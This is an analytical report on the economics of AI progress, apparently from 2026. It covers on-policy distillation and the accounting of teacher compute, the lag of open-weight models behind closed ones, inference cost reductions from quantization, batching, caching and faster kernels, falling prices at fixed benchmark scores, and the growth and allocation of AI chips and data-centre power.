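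If the student assigned a word a probability of 40 percent, the reward is about −3 if the teacher would have assigned it 2 percent, and about +0.7 if the teacher would have assigned it 80 percent. Averaged over the student's writing, the reward is the negative of the reverse KL divergence, which is zero when the two models behave identically.

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives one grade for a whole attempt, so the student doesn't learn which step went wrong. A teacher model can instead grade each part of the attempt. Thinking Machines illustrates this with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the answer is zero because they melt. The student treated the question as arithmetic. The teacher penalised the phrases that began this mistake, but not the wrong final answer, because it was entirely predictable by then.

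On-policy distillation can take much less compute than reinforcement learning. The Qwen team started with an 8-billion-parameter student that had already learned from teachers' text and scored 55.0 percent on the 2024 AIME. Reinforcement learning raised this to 67.6 percent and took 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4 percent and took 1,800. The AIME has only 30 problems, so the scores differ by about two problems, and the tenfold difference in GPU-hours is stronger evidence for distillation. More recently, Wu, Han and Cai, in *Lightning OPD*, calculated the teacher's probabilities in advance instead of running the teacher throughout training. They report 69.9 percent on the same test after 30 GPU-hours. GPU-hours from different studies aren't strictly comparable, because the chips and starting points can differ.

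On-policy distillation works only if the student can already produce something close to what the teacher would write, so developers usually train the student on the teacher's text first. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) finds that the teacher's grades become less reliable further into the student's text. The method also requires the teacher's probabilities for the student's text. A developer can get these from its own models and any model it can download, but usually not from a competitor's closed model.

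### Who pays for the teacher

If DistilBERT needed only 3 percent of BERT's compute for nearly the same performance, its compute-equivalent gain was more than 30. But that 3 percent excludes the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT needed as its teacher. The 1,800 GPU-hours for Qwen's student also exclude the reinforcement learning that made its teacher good at mathematics.

Suppose a company spends 100 units of compute to train a teacher and 1 unit to run it and store its outputs. Training a student on those outputs takes 3 units, and reaching the same performance without a teacher would take 80. The gain is 80 divided by whatever the company counts as the student's cost:

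| What the company counts | Cost per student | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The student's training only | 3 | 27 |
| The student's training and the teacher's outputs | 4 | 20 |
| Everything, with one student | 104 | 0.8 |
| Everything, shared among 10 students | 13.1 | 6 |
| Everything, shared among 100 students | 4.01 | 20 |

Distilling a single student is worse than ordinary training when all the compute is counted, but when 100 students share a teacher, the teacher adds almost nothing to the compute needed for each. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) analyses a case like the last two rows, in which a developer trains a teacher and reuses its stored outputs for many students. As the total compute budget grows, the developer should use a smaller share of it on the teacher.

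The estimated compute saving also depends on the baseline. Thinking Machines estimates that on-policy distillation raised a student's AIME score from 60 to 70 percent with about 9 times less compute than further training on teacher-written text. If the company also has to generate that text, the estimate rises to about 30 times less compute, because the older method needs far more of it. Neither figure includes the compute used to train the teacher. The baseline is an extrapolation, since the company didn't train a student on that much text.

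A rival that only buys a model's outputs can reasonably leave the teacher's training out of its compute total, because someone else paid for it. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. By the usual formula of six operations per parameter per token, training a 32-billion-parameter student for one pass over 4 billion tokens takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or one five-thousandth as much (not counting the Qwen model it started from). In estimates of catch-up progress, such a student looks like a very large advance in software, although most of its reasoning skill came from the compute used to train its teacher.

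### What distillation does at the frontier

Distillation mainly helps followers, but it can also improve a leading company's best product. A developer can train a model that is too large or slow to sell, keep it private, and use it to teach a smaller one for sale. Outside estimates of the smaller model's training compute then omit the compute used to train the larger one.

Nathan Lambert, who works on the open Olmo models, thinks Anthropic has done this. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he recalls that the mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and he credits much of that lead to distillation from internal versions of Opus. Meta distilled some Llama 4 models from a much larger one that was still in training. An outsider would struggle to copy that approach, because the student trains on as much data as the teacher.

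By 2026 many developers were also using distillation to combine skills, because reinforcement learning in one subject tends to weaken what a model learned in another. Hugging Face describes the common solution, which is to train a separate copy of the model for each subject, such as mathematics or programming, and then have all the copies grade a single student. DeepSeek-V4 was trained this way, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra had more than ten teachers. The teachers are usually the same size as the student, but *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a way to transfer the gains from a weaker model's reinforcement learning to a stronger student. These methods can improve on the most capable existing models, but the skills must first be produced by reinforcement learning, which the developer has to run separately for each teacher.

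### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models have parameters that anyone can download. The best ones are mostly Chinese, so people often use their lag behind closed models as a rough measure of how quickly followers catch up. From January to May 2026, they trailed by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index of overall capability, a gap about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The previous estimate, from October 2025, was three months.

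How far open models lag behind closed ones depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October 2026, when the leading open model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. A few months earlier, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. But AISI cautions in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that open models might not match the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026.

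*How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds that open models lag by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't easily train on. The difference matters for distillation because student models may do especially well on the benchmarks their developers had in mind. Part of it may instead arise because outside companies often run the open models for private tests and sometimes run them badly.

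The same analysis finds that the gap has grown since R1 came out in January 2025. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, from August 2026, finds that catch-up time has halved in each generation, but it measures how long open models take to match the first closed model of a new era, such as the first reasoning model. Both findings can be true, because that time can shrink while the gap grows if the leading models also improve faster.

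### How much of the catching up is distillation

In early 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accused, and there is little outside evidence for their claims. When US officials made similar claims about Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, researchers objected that there was no evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

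Lambert estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax could have obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve their post-training meaningfully. He considers DeepSeek's share negligible, but his assumptions about the length of each exchange put it at 1.5 to 4 billion tokens. The upper figure is as much text as DeepSeek used to train the models it distilled from R1. The content of the exchanges matters more than their number, and DeepSeek used some of its exchanges to grade answers and to write replies to politically sensitive questions.

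Even so, Lambert doubts that distillation is a crucial factor. Large-scale reinforcement learning requires a model to learn from its own attempts, and generating them takes most of the compute. Beren agrees in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), arguing that text from a stronger model mostly gives reinforcement learning a good starting point and that the large improvements come afterwards. DeepSeek also trained a version of R1 without such text, which worked, though less efficiently. Beren expects that if Chinese companies lost access to American models, they could pay human experts instead, as American companies already do. He isn't neutral either, since he works at a company that distils other developers' models.

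This is a strong argument that followers could manage without distillation, but it gives less indication of how long they would take. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, calls the evidence patchy but guesses that distillation reduces a tenfold disadvantage in compute several-fold and does not eliminate it. One of his examples is Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers changed other things too, so he treats this result as an upper limit on the gain from distillation.

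The number of months by which Chinese models trail American ones doesn't show how much Chinese progress depends on distillation, because the lag also reflects chips, researchers and published ideas. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask what would happen to the gap if American companies slowed down. If Chinese progress depends heavily on distillation, it should also slow, because better American models to train on would arrive less often. If it depends mostly on Chinese companies' own chips, data and reinforcement learning, they would keep closing the gap.

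## Cheaper inference and faster code

Distillation makes AI cheaper to run by replacing a large model with a smaller one. Developers can also run the same model more efficiently. Many methods for doing this save time and money without reducing the amount of arithmetic, so they don't show up in efficiency measures that count only FLOP.

### Why memory limits speed

A language model handles a request in two stages. During prefill, the chips process the whole prompt at once. During decoding, they produce the answer one token at a time, and for every token they have to move the model's parameters from memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic. Each parameter is then used in only two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so the circuits are idle most of the time while data is being moved. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates the length of each stage as the time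 needed to do the arithmetic or the time needed to move the data, whichever is longer. In its example of a large model answering prompts of 8,000 tokens, the arithmetic takes longer during prefill, and moving the data takes longer during decoding.

Quantization, which means storing each parameter in fewer bits, speeds up decoding because the chip has less data to read from memory for each token. According to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, an H100 has 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory and can read 3,350 GB per second. A dense model with 32 billion parameters takes up 64 GB at 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, so a single H100 can generate at most 3,350 ÷ 64, or about 52, tokens per second for one user. At 4 bits the model takes up 16 GB, and the limit rises to about 209 tokens per second.

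Both models need 64 billion operations per token. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second can do these in less than a tenth of a millisecond, while reading the 16-bit model from memory takes 19 milliseconds. Real speeds are lower than these figures imply, and rounding the parameters too coarsely makes the model's answers worse. The smaller model also leaves 64 GB of the chip's memory free instead of 16 GB, so the chip can serve more users at once.

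### Batching, caching and drafting

A company can use the idle circuits by serving many users at once, which is called batching. The chips read the parameters once and use them to produce a token for each user. With ten users, the 16-bit model in the example would still give each of them almost 52 tokens per second, or about 520 in total. Adding users stops raising the total when the arithmetic takes as long as the memory reads. Epoch AI estimates that this happens at roughly 870 users for a rack of 72 Nvidia chips serving Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot, with 8,000-token prompts. With 25,000-token prompts, it happens at only 130 users, because the arithmetic for attention grows faster than the memory traffic.

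Batching raises total output but slows each customer's answers. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives results from MLCommons, an industry group that runs benchmarks, for a newer Nvidia rack. With five requests at a time, the rack produced 804 tokens per second. With 1,536, it produced 48,929, about 61 times as many, but the speed for each user fell from 161 tokens per second to 32. Nine in ten requests got their first token within 0.2 seconds with five requests at a time, and within 9.2 seconds with 1,536.

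Attention draws on every earlier token, so the program saves arithmetic by storing the intermediate results for each one in the KV cache. Without the cache, writing a 1,000-token answer to an 8,000-token prompt would mean processing about 8.5 million tokens instead of 9,000. However, the program has to read the cache for every new token, and each user needs a separate cache. Kimi K2.6 stores a compressed version, which requires three to four times as much arithmetic for attention during decoding but far less memory traffic.

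A cache can also carry over from one request to the next. An AI agent that edits software sends the model a long, growing history at every step, nearly all of it unchanged from the step before. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report in *AgentX* that such work now dominates commercial inference. In their benchmark of this work, more than 95 percent of the input is already in the cache.

In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes the next several tokens and the main model checks them all in one pass. The program accepts the proposals up to the first mismatch, so reading the main model's parameters once can yield several tokens. Epoch AI estimates that this triples the speed of decoding at a given number of users. The overall gain is a factor of 1.6 to 2, because drafting doesn't speed up prefill, the processing of the prompt.

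Kimi K2.6 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token, which cuts the arithmetic about 30-fold compared with a dense model of the same size. Memory traffic falls by that much only when the model serves a single user. Different tokens use different experts, so once a batch reaches about 100 users, the chips read nearly all the experts from memory.

| Method | Operations per output token | Memory traffic per output token |
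|---|---|---|
| Quantization | Unchanged | Lower |
| Batching | Unchanged | Lower, because users share each reading of the parameters |
| KV cache | Much lower | Includes reading the cache |
| Speculative decoding | Higher, because some proposals are wrong | Lower |
| Mixture-of-experts | Lower | Much lower for one user, little lower for a large batch |

### Faster code

A kernel is a small program that carries out one step of a model's calculations on a chip. Suppose one kernel multiplies two tables of numbers, a second adds a constant to each result, and a third replaces negative results with zero. The first two kernels each write their results to memory, and the next kernel reads them back. A fused kernel does all three steps while the numbers are still on the chip. It does the same arithmetic but avoids two writes and two reads.

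TileRT, an open-source program, takes this to an extreme by compiling the whole decoding step into one kernel that keeps running. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* report that it reached up to 500 tokens per second per user with GLM-5, a model with 744 billion parameters. That is about three times as fast as conventional software on a newer and larger Nvidia system. At the same cost per token, it is at most twice as fast.

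Better scheduling also helps. Decoding keeps the memory busy but leaves some arithmetic capacity idle, and a technique called chunked prefill uses that capacity to start processing the next users' prompts. Epoch AI fitted its calculations to 111 real test runs and found that the chips reached about 65 percent of their top arithmetic speed and 30 percent of their top memory speed. Perfect code could therefore speed up the arithmetic about 1.5-fold and the memory reads about 3.3-fold, though some of the memory gap comes from moving data between chips. Code optimization has a ceiling that better training methods don't have, because a chip can't exceed its top speed.

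### FLOP and elapsed time in training

The NanoGPT speedrun can show how much faster code contributes to training speed, because contestants compete on elapsed time. Gundlach used AI models to estimate how many FLOP each record-setting run took. By these estimates, doing the operations faster contributed only about 1.1-fold to a total improvement of roughly 30-fold, and the rest came from using fewer FLOP. Model size is nearly fixed in this contest, so most of the saving came from reaching the target with less training text.

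The figure is small partly because the contest's 2024 baseline already used fused kernels and other highly tuned code. To look further back, Gundlach broke down the fall in the cost of matching GPT-2, as Byrnes did, but used an earlier replication by Karpathy that cost $672 in 2024. Cheaper hardware cut the cost by a factor of about 10, and needing fewer FLOP cut it by a further factor of about 3. Together they would reduce the original $50,000 cost to about $1,700, so faster code and better utilisation would explain the remaining saving of a little more than twofold. The estimate is rough because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many times GPT-2 went through its training data, and Gundlach thinks the remaining factor could be anything from negligible to reasonably large.

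According to Gundlach, companies put so much work into code because much of it makes larger models possible instead of making existing ones cheaper. A model too big for one chip has to run across many, and without good code the chips would spend most of their time exchanging data. If Gundlach is right, a cost comparison at GPT-2's size understates the value of the work.

### How fast prices have fallen

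Outsiders can see what companies charge for their models but not what they spend to run them, so they usually pick a score on a test and track the lowest cost of reaching it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, calls this expenditure at fixed score. It is a form of catch-up progress, measured in dollars for inference instead of FLOP for training.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, collected archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied each model's lowest price per token by the number of tokens it used on a test, which gave the cost of taking that test. Then they fitted this equation:

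log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

The logit is ln(score/(1 − score)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent. The coefficient β₂ gives the change in price over time for models with the same score. The main results include only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

To separate the causes, Gundlach and colleagues repeated the analysis with open-weight models alone. Any company can sell access to these, so competition should keep their prices close to cost, and a fall in price should mostly reflect better technology. Finally, they divided out a 30 percent yearly fall in the cost of computing hardware:

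| Test | Yearly price fall, all models | Open-weight models only | After removing hardware gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 5.3-fold | 4.6-fold | 3.2-fold |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 4.7-fold | 3.3-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.7-fold | not enough data | not enough data |

The last column gives the paper's estimate that algorithms improve about threefold a year. This estimate is less certain than the overall fall in prices, because its 90 percent interval for GPQA runs from 1.5 to 6.8 and it depends heavily on which models are included. Among all open-weight models, including those that earlier models had already beaten, prices at a fixed GPQA score fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than expected from cheaper hardware alone. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many of these models were built for other purposes,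 such as answering quickly.

The hardware adjustment is uncertain too. Using Epoch AI's (2026) newer estimate that chip performance per dollar rises 49 percent a year barely changes the result. But chips may improve faster at inference than at arithmetic, as Li found for the world's total capacity. If so, hardware would account for some of the threefold gain. The remainder also includes more than the word "algorithmic" suggests, such as distillation and better training data, along with quantization, batching and faster code, which don't reduce the number of operations.

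Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds a faster fall, with the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games dropping about 13-fold a year since 2023. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give an example from GPQA Diamond. In January 2025 a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75 percent at about 30 cents per question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents per question, about 725 times less.

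The choice of tests and scores explains part of the difference between the two studies. Roodman and Bye report yearly price falls of 16- to 19-fold in mathematics and 7- to 10-fold in games. Prices fall at a rate of 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a score, and 4.7-fold two years later. Similarly, Gundlach and colleagues found a 31-fold yearly fall for the highest GPQA scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. An earlier estimate by Epoch AI ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, but it used prices per token, so it didn't count the extra tokens that reasoning models write.

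### What prices leave out

Both studies track the lowest price for reaching a given score. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) instead estimates how price varies with capability across the models on sale. At constant capability, prices per token fell by only about 40 percent a year, or 1.7-fold a year, from January 2025 to July 2026. Other reasonable ways of handling errors in the capability scores give annual declines of 29 to 59 percent. All of the decline came from the release of better models at similar prices, and none of it occurred in 2026.

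Zhu's index measures price per token, so it omits any saving from models that need fewer tokens. He also looked for a fall in the price per completed task and couldn't establish one, but his data covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier. His results therefore don't refute the 13-fold figure, but they suggest that the lowest price for passing a particular test has been falling much faster than the price of AI services in general.

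Profit margins are another problem. *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing*, written for the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, began as an attempt to infer costs from the lowest price on the market. But it notes that DeepSeek, one of the cheapest sellers of its own models, reported a theoretical profit of 545 percent over cost. With that margin, DeepSeek's prices could fall more than sixfold without any technical improvement. Prices can also be below cost when investors cover a company's losses, and they can rise when demand outgrows the supply of chips.

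Benchmarks may exaggerate how much the cost of inference has fallen. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) notes that distilled models tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere. A cheap model that matches an expensive one on GPQA may fail more often in real work, where the customer also pays for retries and for people to check the results.

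### From cheaper inference to greater capability

The simplest way to turn cheaper inference into capability is to let a model reason for longer. In OpenAI's chart for its o1 model, about 100 times as much inference compute raised the score on the AIME from around 20 to 80 percent. If prices fell tenfold a year, a developer could buy that much more compute for the same money after two years.

Newer models can also reach the same score with fewer tokens. Epoch AI compares two OpenAI models that each solved about 27 percent of the problems on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million tokens to do this. In December, GPT-5.2 used 5 million, but each of its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold.

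Another option is to make more attempts. If a model solves a problem one time in ten and its attempts are independent, ten attempts give a 65 percent chance of at least one success, and 44 give 99 percent. This helps only if something can identify the right answer, such as a program that tests the model's code. A company can also run more agents side by side. In *The Epoch Brief*, Stewart (2026) estimates that at the upper end, nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist if they ran on cheap models. Whether software progress can sustain itself depends partly on how much research that many agents could do.

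The cost of running the best models has meanwhile risen. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of a record score on their three tests has grown 3- to 18-fold a year. Newer models are often larger and write far more reasoning. If a token becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes 100 times as many tokens, the record costs ten times as much. In an extreme case from 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles.

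Some progress that looks like better software comes from higher spending. With the cost of running the test held constant, GPQA scores improved about half as fast as they did when cost was allowed to vary. Spending made much less difference on the mathematics and programming tests. On the mock AIME, a model that cost $0.10 to run did about as well as a $1.00 model had three months earlier.

Faster inference can also make reinforcement learning cheaper, because the model generates its attempts through inference. A kernel that doubles decoding speed lets the same chips produce more attempts per day, even though it removes no operations from the training run.

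## Buying, building and renting more hardware

A company that wants more computing power can buy new chips and build somewhere to run them, rent chips that another company owns, or move its own chips from one job to another. New chips add to the world's supply, while renting and moving only change who uses existing chips and for what. Most public figures on this come from Epoch AI, which estimates them from sales reports, financial filings and satellite images, and some have wide ranges.

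### From an order to a working chip

Most companies that design AI chips, including Nvidia and Google, send their designs to TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer. TSMC prints the circuits on silicon wafers using machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, the most expensive part of a chip is its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), whose speed limits how fast a model can generate text. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of this memory and ship it to TSMC, which joins it with the processor in one package. TSMC makes the processor about 16 weeks before the chip ships and does the packaging about 8 weeks before, so an order takes months even without shortages.

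In 2025, memory and packaging for AI chips were in short supply. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and of the capacity of TSMC's main packaging process that year, but only about 12 percent of the most advanced processor wafers. A chip designer that needs more wafers can in principle outbid the makers of phones and other devices. But AI chips already take nearly all of the HBM and packaging, so increasing their supply requires new production lines. In December 2025 a Micron executive called the memory shortage "the most significant disconnect between demand and supply" in 25 years in the industry.

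Manufacturers are adding capacity quickly. TSMC could package 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month for AI chips at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 two years later. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that TSMC plans to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, with customers still asking for more. Output can also jump when a new chip design arrives. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 65 percent more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. The newer chips were also more powerful, so the total computing power it shipped doubled.

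### Sites and power

Finished chips need a building, cooling and a power connection. A site that draws a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes, takes about 2.1 years to build, according to Epoch AI. Installing the chips is much faster. In May 2025, the cloud company CoreWeave reported a gap of about three months between delivery and paid use, which had shrunk to weeks by the end of that year. A company therefore has to commit to a large site well before TSMC makes the chips that will fill it. The largest known site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. Meta's Hyperion should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028.

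Epoch AI estimates that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened in August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. The record for electrical power has doubled only every ten months, or grown about 2.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The ratio of the two annual growth factors is about 1.4, which matches the yearly improvement in the energy efficiency of leading chips.

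More efficient chips haven't reduced the demand for electricity. The computation a chip delivers per watt rises each year, but the computation it delivers per dollar has risen at about the same rate. A dollar spent on chips therefore adds about as much power demand as it did before, and a company that triples its spending needs roughly three times as much new power. OpenAI's data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. By then AI data centres worldwide drew tens of gigawatts, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. If the grid can't supply a new site with power, the chips bought for it stay in storage.

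### How much of the growth comes from money

Epoch AI's estimates cover different things and different periods:

| What is growing | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5-fold | Since 2020 |
| Cost of training | 3.5-fold | Trend as of November 2026 |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | Since 2024 |
| Total computing power of all AI chips | 3.3-fold | Since 2022 |
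| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49-fold | 2023 to 2025 |

Training compute equals the money spent on a run multiplied by the operations each dollar buys. If spending rises 3.5-fold a year and a dollar buys 1.49 times as much, training compute should rise about 5.2-fold, which is close to the observed fivefold growth. Spending contributes 1.8 doublings a year and better chips contribute 0.6, so spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth. Longer training runs count as spending here, because a developer that keeps a cluster for twice as long pays about twice as much.

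The close match is partly luck, since the training trend starts in 2020 and the chip trend in 2023. Since the early 2010s, performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years, or grown 1.32-fold a year. At that rate, training compute is predicted to grow 4.6-fold a year, with spending accounting for about four fifths of the growth. Both predictions fall within the 4- to 6-fold range that Epoch AI gives for actual growth.

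The 1.49 figure also omits gains from lower-precision arithmetic. A developer that moves from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic gets roughly twice as many operations per second from the same chip. The figure is based on operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so it doesn't count this gain. This source of growth is nearly exhausted, because common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4.

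The chip market as a whole shows almost the same split. In Epoch AI's quarterly data, spending on AI chips in constant dollars rose 16-fold, from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to $60 billion at the end of 2025, while performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold. Together they multiplied the computing power sold per quarter by 40. Measured in doublings, spending again accounts for three quarters of that growth. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an earlier survey of more than 500 systems, similarly attributes the growth in training compute mainly to larger clusters, which by then had over 100,000 chips and cost billions of dollars.

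The split varies a lot from year to year because chips improve in jumps. Performance per dollar rose only about 6 percent a year from early 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The split also varies between buyers. At the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e delivered about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, partly because Google pays the manufacturing cost plus its partner's margin, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's larger margin. A company that designs its own chips can therefore get more hardware from the same budget.

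### Why training can't outgrow the chip supply for long

Suppose the largest training run uses 1 percent of the world's AI chips. If the compute used by the largest run grows 5-fold a year and the chip supply grows 2.5-fold, the run's share of chips doubles every year. The largest run would need 64 percent of all chips after six years, and more than exist after seven. A developer could delay this by training for longer or using each chip better, but both have limits.

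The total supply of computing power has recently grown faster than 2.5-fold a year, but its growth rate should fall closer to that figure. If companies sell 4 units of computing power in one year, 10 in the next and 25 in the year after, sales grow 2.5-fold each year, while the total goes from 4 to 14 to 39, growing 3.5-fold and then 2.8-fold. The total's growth rate approaches that of sales as the early years make up less of the total. Sales growth has itself slowed from about 6-fold a year in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

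Training compute has grown faster than the supply of chips for years. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. Over five years, that rate multiplies supply by about 64, while growth of 5-fold a year multiplies training compute by about 3,100. Developers covered most of the difference by using a larger share of the world's chips for single training runs, making the runs longer and lowering the precision of the arithmetic.

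### Who uses the world's chips

Developers can keep increasing their share because other companies still use most of the world's AI chips. By the end of 2025, companies had sold chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s, of which perhaps 16 million were running. Epoch AI gives these estimates for the five developers with the most computing power:

| Developer | Capacity in December 2025, in H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
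|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

These add up to about 6.1 million, or 38 percent of the chips that were running. The rest served cloud customers, smaller developers, companies running open-weight models, and systems that choose advertisements and social media posts. Google and Meta together own about a third of the world's supply, but use much of it for other businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use.

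OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total roughly tripled in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) shows how soon such a gap in growth rates must close. If OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20 percent of the world's computing power, and theirs quadruples every year while the total triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80 percent in five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the chip supply.

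A developer can quickly increase its share of the world's AI computing power by renting. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of the Colossus 1 data center, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceX, which had taken over Elon Musk's AI company xAI. Colossus 1 was already built, and its capacity equals a quarter of Anthropic's estimated total at the end of 2025. But Anthropic may pay up to $15 billion a year for the whole deal, more than it spent on all its computing in 2025. The deal added nothing to the world's supply, since SpaceX gave up the use of the chips that Anthropic rented.

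Competition for existing chips raises their price. GPU rental prices rose about 30 percent from the start of 2026 to May, which Epoch AI attributes mostly to OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple its 2025 figure, and Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. When rents rise, some of the extra spending goes to higher prices for the same chips, so spending is an unreliable guide to how much computing power a developer has gained.

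### Dividing one company's chips

A developer has to divide its chips between inference for its users and research. Research includes final training runs, which produce the models the developer releases, and smaller-scale experiments with new methods. The compute used for these experiments is called experiment compute. OpenAI split its capacity about evenly between research and inference in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024. Its research compute therefore grew less than fourfold in 2025, even though its total capacity quadrupled.

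Final training runs take under 30 percent of research compute at leading developers. In 2024 most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments, and Epoch AI sees the same pattern at other companies. Most public trends track the compute for a released model's final training run, so they count only a small part of the compute its developer used to make it.

A developer can also train a much larger model without getting new chips by shifting computing power from other uses. Suppose a company uses 50 percent of its yearly computing power to serve users, 35 percent for experiments and 15 percent for a final training run. Moving 30 percentage points from serving users to the final run would triple the run's compute. Giving the run everything would increase its compute less than sevenfold, and the company could do this only once. At the historical growth rate of fivefold a year, a sevenfold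 increase equals about 14 months of growth.

A company that serves fewer users loses revenue that it needs to pay for chips. This loss is growing, because demand for AI appears to be rising faster than the capacity to serve it. Epoch AI estimates from indirect evidence that users' demand for tokens, for a model of fixed size and price, grows about 10-fold a year. Anthropic has already cut its customers' quotas at peak hours. Taking chips from experiments instead avoids the loss of revenue, but researchers can then test fewer ideas, which may slow the improvement in software.

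### Why FLOP undercounts new hardware

Measuring hardware by its peak arithmetic speed works reasonably well for pre-training, but badly for running AI agents, which depends more on memory. In Li's comparison, the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold.

The first figure combines chip sales with the Inference Performance Index. Li designed this index in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026) to compare chips by their memory and the communication between them as well as by FLOP per second. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the total memory speed of all the world's chips grew about 4.1-fold a year, while their total arithmetic speed grew 3.4-fold.

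The amount of memory on a chip also limits how many users it can serve. The 32-billion-parameter model from the earlier example fills 64 of an H100's 80 gigabytes, which leaves 16 for the users' KV caches. A chip with 120 gigabytes would leave 56, so 50% more memory gives 3.5 times as much room for users, even if the chip's arithmetic and memory are no faster. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) argues that standard models of chip performance miss this limit. When memory is full, a chip can't take on more users, so it may leave most of its arithmetic speed and memory speed unused. Communication between chips tends to be the next limit.

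Specifications can understate the gain from newer hardware, as a comparison of two Nvidia systems shows. The newer GB300 has 1.5 times the arithmetic speed of the GB200, the same memory speed, and about 1.5 times as much memory, and it costs 1.2 times as much to run. If only arithmetic and memory speed mattered, it could deliver at most 1.25 times as much per dollar. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* reports a measured gain of up to 2.31 times on a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion parameters. The extra memory made it possible to spread the model across the rack in a more efficient way that didn't fit on the older system. Typical gains may be smaller.

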